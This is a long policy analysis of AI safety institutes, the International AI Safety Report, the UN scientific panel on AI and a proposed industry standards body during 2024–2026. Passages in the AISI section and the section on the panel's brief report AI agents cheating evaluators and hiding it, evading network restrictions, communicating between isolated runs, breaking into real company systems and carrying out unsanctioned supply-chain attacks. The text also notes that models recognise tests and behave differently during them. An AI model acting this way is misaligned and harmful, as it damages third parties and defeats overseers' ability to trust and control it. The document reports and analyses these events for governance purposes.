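Governments have no seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board, but their AI safety institutes can test frontier models themselves. Most of these institutes cannot require labs to provide models, so they rely on voluntary agreements to share unreleased models, which labs could end.

### Expert testers without legal powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three institutes, which the UK, the US and Japan set up between November 2023 and February 2024. All three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers. Their main job was to test models, but they also did research, wrote guidelines and brought companies, officials and academics together. The European Union's AI Office does similar work but also enforces the AI Act.

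A pre-release test begins when a lab gives an institute access to a model. To measure the model's hacking skill, testers might set it "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which it has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They might then ask it to attack a simulated company network, which takes many steps. Other testers try to get past the model's safeguards. The institute tells the lab what it found, so the lab can fix some problems before release. The institute may also publish a summary.

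The result of a test depends partly on how much computing power the testers let the model use. AISI, the British institute, found that raising the usual limit let AI agents solve harder tasks. A test that stops an agent early can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless, and two institutes that set different limits may reach different conclusions about the same model.

Labs and governments both have reasons to want these tests. A lab gets help with questions it is badly placed to answer, such as whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work, and can tell customers and legislators that a government has examined its product. Officials get early warning of dangerous abilities. Institute staff often come from both labs and government, and by February 2024 AISI had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford University. An institute therefore meets Guston's first two criteria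 for a boundary organization fairly easily. It has more trouble with the third, because it formally answers only to its government. Labs have considerable power over an institute because they can withhold their models, but they are not responsible for how well it works.

### The British institute

The UK government set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its budget was about £50 million a year, when most other institutes had around $10 million, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

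The institute survived a change of ruling party in July 2024. In February 2025 the new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its research seems to have changed less than the new name suggested. The institute has since studied whether chatbots flatter their users, how well they persuade people and whether they admit to being AI, as well as how they might help criminals.

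Labs work with AISI under voluntary agreements. AISI reported at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere had signed broader agreements with the British government that include commitments to work with the institute. A new partnership with Google DeepMind provided for shared data and joint publications. Microsoft signed an agreement in May 2026. AISI's access sometimes goes well beyond testing new models. In 2026, for example, it stress-tested the monitors that frontier labs use to watch AI systems inside their own companies.

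AISI's many publications include the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its first public analysis of how frontier models were changing, which drew on two years of testing. In 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. That July, it said that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capability, which makes scores harder to interpret.

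Some of these findings were unwelcome to the labs that cooperate with AISI. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that victims rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. This is good evidence that relying on voluntary access has not stopped the institute from publishing unfavorable findings, though outsiders cannot tell whether it softened the report or left anything out.

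The institute also caused a serious incident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed this, tightened the security of its tests and published an investigation in October into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. AISI conducted that investigation itself, but an institute that tests dangerous abilities also needs someone else to inspect it.

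### The American institute under two presidents

The US AI Safety Institute began in the Commerce Department under President Biden with $10 million and about a dozen staff. For the 2025 financial year, his administration asked Congress for another $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reported that the institute's budget was still $10 million a year in November 2026, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

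OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Late that year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute. It reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the earlier agreements had by then been renegotiated to align them with directives from the Secretary of Commerce.

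The testing has had practical results. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI credited the American institute with insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities and said it fixed them within one business day. Everyone involved benefits from finding such flaws, but a finding that a model was too dangerous to release would test the relationship much more. There is no public example of such a finding.

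The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. CAISI kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also had to assess foreign AI and help American AI spread. When CAISI's chief of staff presented its work in March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas, including supporting the adoption of AI in the US economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

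In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the institute's second renaming. Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a cabinet secretary correcting a reporter's wording during a nationwide halt to air traffic. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly the same as those CAISI received in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which fits poorly with the institute's role as a tester that other governments are supposed to trust as neutral.

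### Three directors in four months

CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its duties. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director, Collin Burns, and removed him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the American coverage, reports that sources told the Washington Post that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. If that is right, officials removed him because of the experience that qualified him to work between a lab and a government.

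Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him but resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

In June the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The centre still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that month, and in July a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Meanwhile, Congress asked why other safety reports had stopped. National security can justify keeping some results secret, but a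 tester that publishes mainly about its own country's competitors will find it hard to persuade other countries that it is impartial.

A presidential order in June also asked developers to submit new models for voluntary government review. Officials finished the review framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details are confidential. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore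 cannot check how well labs and officials are cooperating under the framework.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

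The centre still does technical work. In late 2026 NIST was inviting comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. It had also published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. But a new administration had changed the institute's purpose, leadership and publications without closing it, whereas Congress had needed to cut off funding to get rid of the Office of Technology Assessment.

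A law might have protected the institute somewhat by defining its mission and requiring it to publish, though a president could still have appointed a director who cared little about either. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year, but Congress did not. OpenAI was again asking for more funding and support for the institute in 2026. The institute's supporters therefore have more political influence than the Office of Technology Assessment's did, but labs that want it to be better funded may not want it to be more independent.

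### What if a lab says no?

An institute can do little to a lab that withholds a model before release, but it can test the public version afterward. This works reasonably well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it lets governments examine models from Chinese companies with which they have no agreement. With a closed model, testers may have to use the lab's ordinary service with its safeguards switched on, and they learn about a danger only after the public has access to the model.

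A lab that disagrees with a finding can still release its model. AISI could then publish its view, but CAISI apparently could not do so for a leading American model after June 2026. The US government did compel Anthropic to act that month over the jailbreak in Fable 5, but it used export controls to do so (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

Critics worry mainly that voluntary access makes testers dependent on the companies they test. Araujo and colleagues note that the institutes' relationship with industry has been "productively close" but might affect their impartiality. The pressure need not involve threats. Suppose early testing gives a lab $4 million worth of free expertise and good publicity, but has a 30% chance of finding something alarming. If a blunt public report of that finding would cost the lab $20 million in delays and lost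 sales, the expected cost is $6 million, so the lab declines. If the institute instead offers time to fix problems and a less detailed report, an alarming finding might cost only $10 million. The expected cost falls to $3 million, and the lab agrees.

The public probably benefits from this bargain, because a flaw that the lab fixes quietly is better than one that nobody finds. But the institute also learns which kinds of report help it keep its access. Competition between labs can reduce the pressure to write such reports, because a lab that refuses to take part when all its rivals do looks as though it has something to hide. CAISI works with most of the leading American labs, so a refusal would stand out. It would stand out less if the labs all objected to the same thing, such as publishing results that embarrass them all.

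Defenders of the voluntary model reply that legal powers would have slowed the institutes or reduced their access. The argument about speed is convincing. The British institute said it had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, three months after its launch. The European Commission, which has legal powers, could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A British law would also have had to define a frontier model and a dangerous result while testers were still working out how to measure either.

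The evidence on access is weaker. Nobody has shown that labs give less useful access where the law requires it, and Europe's experience is too recent to tell. A company may well show less to an inspector who can fine it, and may send lawyers to meetings that engineers would otherwise attend. The voluntary model was a sensible way to start, but by 2026 the institutes knew far more about testing than they had in 2023. A government could now require labs to provide access before release and leave any penalties to a separate regulator, though testers would still need help from the labs' engineers.

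### Ten members and three joint tests

The institutes' international network began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Their experts first met in San Francisco that November. Some members, such as Kenya and Australia, had not yet said whether they would set up an institute.

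The network has published three joint testing exercises, all intended mainly to find out whether different institutes can run the same test and get comparable results.

| Date | Led by | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
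| Early 2025 | Singapore and Japan | The safeguards of two models in ten languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and automated scoring still needed human checks |
| July 2025 | Singapore and the UK | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Agents need their own testing methods, because they take many steps and use other software |

In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the country contributed to both parts through a government research agency, a university and two specialist organizations. Smaller members can therefore do useful work without an institute as large as Britain's, particularly on languages and local conditions that British or American testers would miss.

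These results are modest but useful, because two governments that disagree about whether a model can help with a cyberattack first need to know whether they ran the same test. But the exercises did not require the labs to reveal secrets, and they gave no government a reason to restrict anything.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change probably also made the network easier for the US to support, since it had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. The UK became the network's coordinator.

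The US stayed in the network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026) said afterwards that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement science. Every member looks after its own interests, and the network can probably function despite this as long as it works only on measurement methods. Members would find it much harder to agree that an American model was too dangerous to release.

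In February 2026 the members published their points of agreement and open questions, including how to test a whole AI system with the tools and software around a model, as AISI reported. They met again in Seoul in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, and issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests, which score a model's answers without a person judging each one, often by using another language model. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guidance is for outside evaluators and organizations that assess models for governments and businesses. In late 2026 the network was an active technical group with no power over its members or the labs.

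### Which outside advice the network followed

Two assessments from autumn 2024 allow the network to be compared with what outsiders hoped for. CSIS made nine recommendations in a paper partly funded by Microsoft, one of the companies the institutes now test. *Safer together*, a post on the blog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on a report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

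| Recommendation | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a few achievable projects | CSIS | Followed, with three joint tests and guidance on one type of testing |
| Meet regularly, perhaps every six months | CSIS | Roughly followed in 2025 and 2026 |
| Let members specialize | Both | Partly followed, in who led each joint test |
| Give more say to members that contribute more, with the US aiming to lead | CSIS | The UK, which spends far more than the US, coordinates |
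| Create a secretariat | *Safer together* | Partly followed, through the UK's role |
| Recognize one another's test results | *Safer together* | No public scheme |
| Give civil society a place | *Safer together* | No formal place |

The network may have done some of these things without the advice, since meeting regularly is an obvious step. It has largely followed the suggestions that make technical cooperation easier, but has not adopted those that would commit governments to accepting another country's judgement or sharing influence with outsiders.

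*Safer together* compared three kinds of secretariat. A rotating secretariat shares influence between countries but may lose experience and change direction with each new host. A permanent secretariat in a single country is more stable but may favour its host. An international organization such as the OECD could offer legitimacy and steady funding, but might act slowly and find it harder to work with labs. The British coordinator's role resembles the second option but is not permanent. This arrangement suits a small network, although one government's budget cut could leave it without an organizer.

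If institutes recognized one another's tests, labs would not have to repeat similar ones in several countries and might be willing to share more. But an institute that relied on a partner's tests would be vulnerable if the partner stopped publishing. *Safer together* warned in 2024 that political shifts could end cooperation between institutes and make relying on a partner very damaging. CAISI's silence about leading American models is a milder version of that problem.

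The same article advised the institutes to guard against capture by industry and treat civil society as a voice for accountability. The American institute once involved outsiders through a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, campaign groups and public bodies that helped to develop guidance. But members of a consortium can only advise an institute; they cannot stop it from suppressing a result. A few independent experts would do more to prevent this if they had security clearance and the right to tell a legislature when they think an institute has suppressed something important.

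### Who an institute can afford to displease

Taxpayers fund the institutes, so no lab can cut their budgets directly. But labs provide access to unreleased models and the time of the engineers who built them, which are harder to replace than money. AISI can afford to do a lot of its own research, but CAISI has $10 million a year and must compete for specialists with companies that could spend that much on a handful of researchers.

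AISI answers to British ministers and CAISI to the Commerce Department, with the White House increasingly involved. Neither labs nor civil society has a formal vote, but labs can withhold their models. A legislature could improve this arrangement by appointing the institute's director for a fixed term and requiring the institute to explain why it keeps any result secret. CAISI would also need these protections if it worked alongside the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI, because labs could otherwise choose whichever tester asked for less.

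The institutes share test results, guidance and free software such as AISI's Inspect, which lets other researchers run and check tests. The software may stay useful longer than any single result, because labs, universities and foreign governments can use it without trusting AISI's conclusions.

A lab that ignores an institute faces no fine, but it may lose some goodwill with officials, and a government can use other powers against it, as happened to Anthropic in June. Government purchasing offers a more predictable incentive. CAISI has an agreement with the US government's purchasing agency to support the testing of AI models that federal offices might use. If those offices refused to buy a model that had not passed, its lab would lose those sales, and it would know the conditions in advance.

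## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

The safety institutes mostly test particular models. Two international groups assess the overall evidence on AI, much as the IPCC does for the climate. The International AI Safety Report covers the risks of the most capable models, while the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers almost all aspects of non-military AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

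Neither group needs governments to approve its wording, so both can publish much faster than the IPCC. But this also means no government has endorsed their findings.

### Who writes the Safety Report

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. All 28 governments attending and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. The summit also gave Bengio's team its mandate to assemble evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

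More than 30 people wrote the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). They summarize existing research and do not recommend policies. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to several groups:

- An advisory panel, whose members governments and international organizations nominate, gives technical feedback.
- Senior advisers, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, comment as individual researchers. These two disagree widely about how dangerous AI is.
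- Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 draft, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or any of the leading Chinese labs.
- About 30 organizations reviewed it as civil society. They range from the Ada Lovelace Institute to NASSCOM, which is the trade association of India's software industry.

None of these reviewers can insist on a change. The writers consider their comments and use them "where appropriate". Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, although its disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent even his views. At the IPCC, by contrast, authors draft the summary and governments approve each line.

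The 2026 edition names 29 countries that nominated advisers, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD. The countries include Britain, China, France, India, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The United States took part in the advisory panel for the 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 list. The report has not lost much American expertise, because many of its writers work at American universities and most of the leading American labs reviewed it. But the US government now has less reason to treat the report as partly its own. Nominating an adviser is also weak support, since it doesn't commit a country to any finding.

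### What the 2026 edition found

The report estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. More than half the population used them in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated policies for managing severe risks, and several released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

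The summary of the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement about AI progress to 2030 by calling three scenarios plausible without choosing between them. Progress could slow, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It could also continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

This makes the report acceptable to people who expect very different futures, which is useful in a boundary object. But it is less useful to a minister deciding how much to spend on preparing for rapid progress, because that decision depends on how likely each future is. The team has tried to address this by drawing on more specific scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

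The second edition is also narrower. The 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 report leaves most of these topics to others, including the UN panel.

### Forty experts and a vote

The UN General Assembly created the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in one resolution in August 2025. The panel supplies evidence, and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss it.

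More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a list balanced by region and gender, and the General Assembly voted on it in February 2026. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The United States had asked for the recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation. Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote.

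The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States, two from China and two from Germany, and no other country has more than one. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two bodies is not fully independent confirmation.

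In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report, less than five months after its members took office. The report represents a "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

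The panel sometimes presents conflicting results side by side. In the United States, employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so the two studies may have measured different things.

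Guterres had a simple message for governments at the launch: "Do not wait," according to the United Nations (2026).

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN. It drew delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

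The meeting's main product was a co-chairs' summary of the discussions and the points on which views were converging. Recurring themes included access to AI in poorer countries, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. No delegation has to sign a co-chairs' summary, so it is easier to produce than a treaty or a negotiated declaration, but it doesn't bind anyone.

The Dialogue will meet next in New York in May 2027. The panel's next annual report will inform that meeting, according to Mila. Bengio founded Mila, a Quebec research institute that also provides staff for the Safety Report.

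### Faster than the IPCC, with less consent

The two bodies differ more in their breadth and their link to governments than in their speed.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A full edition about once a year, with shorter updates | A yearly report, with briefs on urgent subjects |
| Control of the text | The chair and writers | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
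| Breadth | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Governments' consent | Governments nominate advisers, who can only comment | The General Assembly appointed the members but does not review their findings |

Under either process, no government can block publication by refusing to agree on a date, which would have avoided the dispute that has held up the IPCC's seventh assessment. A government also can't remove an inconvenient chart. The writers may still soften a passage to keep a government or a lab cooperative, and readers would have trouble detecting this. The IPCC publishes its drafts and the comments on them, so outsiders can at least see who asked for a change.

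The UN panel has the stronger claim to legitimacy, since 117 countries voted for its members. But the Assembly did not approve the panel's conclusions, so a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it. The United States can add that it voted against the panel. By contrast, a government that disputes an IPCC summary has to explain why it approved the text.

The Safety Report can go into more depth because its subject is narrower. The UN panel has to cover farming, schools, jobs, human rights and cyberattacks in one document, so it cannot spend long on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. But its breadth gives countries that are unlikely ever to build a frontier model more reason to read its work, and probably helped it win their votes.

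### Evidence that labs hold and that soon goes out of date

Much of the best evidence on AI consists of tests and incident records inside a few companies. Climate scientists, by contrast, use the same temperature records around the world, and a government cannot easily conceal changes in the weather. The UN panel points out that AI companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. It concludes that society's assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

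Selective publication could mislead even a careful assessor. Suppose five labs each run ten tests for a dangerous ability, and two of each lab's tests give alarming results. If every lab publishes only the other eight, the assessor will read 40 reassuring results and no alarming ones, although a fifth of all the results were alarming. Real labs publish some unflattering results, but outsiders can't tell how many they hold back.

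Complete disclosure would not solve the whole problem, because the tests are becoming less informative. Models sometimes learn the answers to public tests during training. Others score so highly that a test can no longer distinguish them from better models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, which leaves little room for the next model to show improvement. Models also increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently during them.

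Reviewers from AI labs can correct the Safety Report's mistakes about their own models, but they don't have to disclose what else they know. The British AI Security Institute provides part of the report's secretariat and also tests unreleased models under agreements with labs. Because the report draws on existing research, the institute's confidential results probably stay out of it. Neither Bengio's team nor the UN panel has anything like the subpoena power that the Office of Technology Assessment had, but they could seek access agreements like the 1998 memorandum on Harvard's health records.

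Evidence on AI also goes out of date quickly. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a year-old measurement is too low by a factor of three to eight. Five months after the Safety Report published its half-hour figure in February, the UN panel expected agents to manage tasks that take programmers days or weeks "soon" if the trend continued. The comparison is not exact, because the half-hour figure covers only tasks that agents complete reliably, but a reader who still relied on it in autumn would have been badly misinformed.

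Both bodies recognize that this leaves governments with what they call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may lock in a rule that doesn't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late. Publishing more often helps a little. Bengio's team issued two short updates between its full editions, in October and November 2025, and the UN panel has begun to publish briefs on single subjects.

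### The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

The first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September 2026 and dealt with a serious incident. Between May and July that year, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The brief describes its sources as disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research.

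Two months is very fast for an international assessment. The panel managed it partly by releasing an unedited version, which it plans to replace with updated ones while keeping earlier versions available. This is a sensible way to handle changing evidence, because readers can see what the panel has revised. But the brief would have been much worse if the companies had said nothing.

The brief concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any.

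Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. In their view, the system did what its builders set it up to do. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, left them few legitimate ways to reach it and did not secure the environment properly. They think that describing the agents as causing the damage, as the brief does, shifts blame from the company to the model. They also object to describing agents as making a "sacrifice" or "recognising a safety conflict", because this attributes human motives to software. They would rely more on legal liability, which doesn't require anyone to settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

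The criticism is partly unfair. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident. The brief attributes the agents' behaviour to companies' choices about training and deployment, and it discusses liability and insurance. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless with a system that is hard to control. But the critics are right that the choice of explanation matters. Officials who see the incident as an alignment problem will probably ask AI researchers for a solution, while those who see it as negligence will ask lawyers and safety inspectors. The panel may avoid policy recommendations, but it was doing boundary work when it decided how to describe the incident.

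### The call by 21 countries and the EU

On the day the brief came out, a group of governments called for tighter control of frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, when the Dutch government published the statement, 21 countries had signed.

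The statement calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

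These requests go well beyond the Safety Report and the UN panel, which both avoid recommendations. But the statement commits its signatories to very little. They call for mandatory testing without promising a law to require it, and they ask countries only to "explore" the new institution.

The list of signatories also has large gaps. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The missing countries included the two that develop almost all the leading models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's G20 presidency.

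The UN Security Council discussed the dangers of frontier AI on 23 September. Bengio told it that no country could contain the risks alone, and asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for systems to report and classify incidents quickly, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed ways for states to assess models. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports both this objection and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The American government seems to object less to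 cooperation than to cooperating through a body in which every country has a vote.

### Has either body changed a decision?

No public record seems to connect a particular decision by a lab or a government to the Safety Report or the UN panel. The 21-country statement looks like the best candidate, since it mentions AI systems that evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real systems. But it came out on the same day as the panel's brief, and leaders of 20 countries can hardly have negotiated it in a day. More likely, the statement and the brief were both responses to the same events.

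*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies meeting in Paris in November promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings after serious incidents. Bengio had asked the Security Council for something similar, but so had Altman, and the Frontier Model Forum and the safety institutes were already working on both. The twelve company safety policies counted in the Safety Report are also weak evidence of its influence, because many of those companies had promised such policies in Seoul before the first edition appeared.

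The reports may still have had some influence. Assessments often influence officials by changing what they take for granted, which leaves few traces. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. News about AI probably explains most of that increase, and nobody can say how much the reports added. Governments could make any influence easier to see by citing the report passages they rely on when drafting rules.

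Two commentaries, one from before the Geneva meeting and one from after it, argue that governments lack the institutions they need to act on AI safety. In *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, Knight argues that governments largely agree on the problems but have few ways to act together. She would judge the Dialogue by whether it leaves lasting arrangements, such as networks for sharing information about failures between countries and independent capacity to test models. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* finds that governments produce principles faster than they build institutions to apply them. It proposes a federation of safety institutes with common incident-reporting standards, which countries could build without waiting for a political agreement.

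This view is mostly right. A finding is more likely to lead to change if an official must respond to it by a set date. The IPCC's reports feed into a yearly conference and a scheduled review of national targets, while the AI reports feed into a two-day meeting that doesn't have to decide anything. The network of safety institutes could respond to some findings, for example by rerunning a test whose result the UN panel had questioned.

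But Knight runs a foundation and sees a large role for philanthropy in funding these institutions. Networks for sharing lessons would mainly solve problems of knowledge. The climate convention has had permanent institutions for three decades, and its members still free ride. To get labs to act against their own interests, the institutions would also need a way to impose consequences on labs that ignore a finding.

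### Independent of governments, and answerable to few

The British government and Mila staff the Safety Report's secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The UN panel relies on UN staff and on donors listed in its report. The Safety Report could lose much of its support if one British government changed its mind, so it would be safer with contributions from several of the countries that nominate its advisers.

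Bengio is ultimately responsible for the Safety Report, and no other body can reject its text. The UN panel answers to the General Assembly only in that the Assembly appointed its members and can replace them when their terms end in February 2029. Labs have no formal say in either body, though both bodies rely on their evidence. So neither body has the two balanced lines of accountability in Guston's theory. This independence protects their findings, but it also means no government or lab has to defend those findings.

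They produce reports and briefs that officials in almost any country can use as a common starting point. A common definition of a serious AI incident might be more useful, since labs and governments are already asking for one and the UN panel has experts from every region who could draft it.

A government or lab that ignores either body faces no penalty. The United States voted against the UN panel without consequence, and a lab that refused to answer the panel's questions would risk at most criticism in the next report.

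## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in late 2026, would set rules for the companies that develop the most capable models. The International AI Safety Report sets none, so labs can ignore it. The three labs modeled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms have to join and that can fine or expel them. FINRA is backed by a federal law and a federal agency, but the labs decided to go ahead without either.

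### From an essay in July to a plan in September

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal in July 2026. He called on the United States to create an organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organization would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power.

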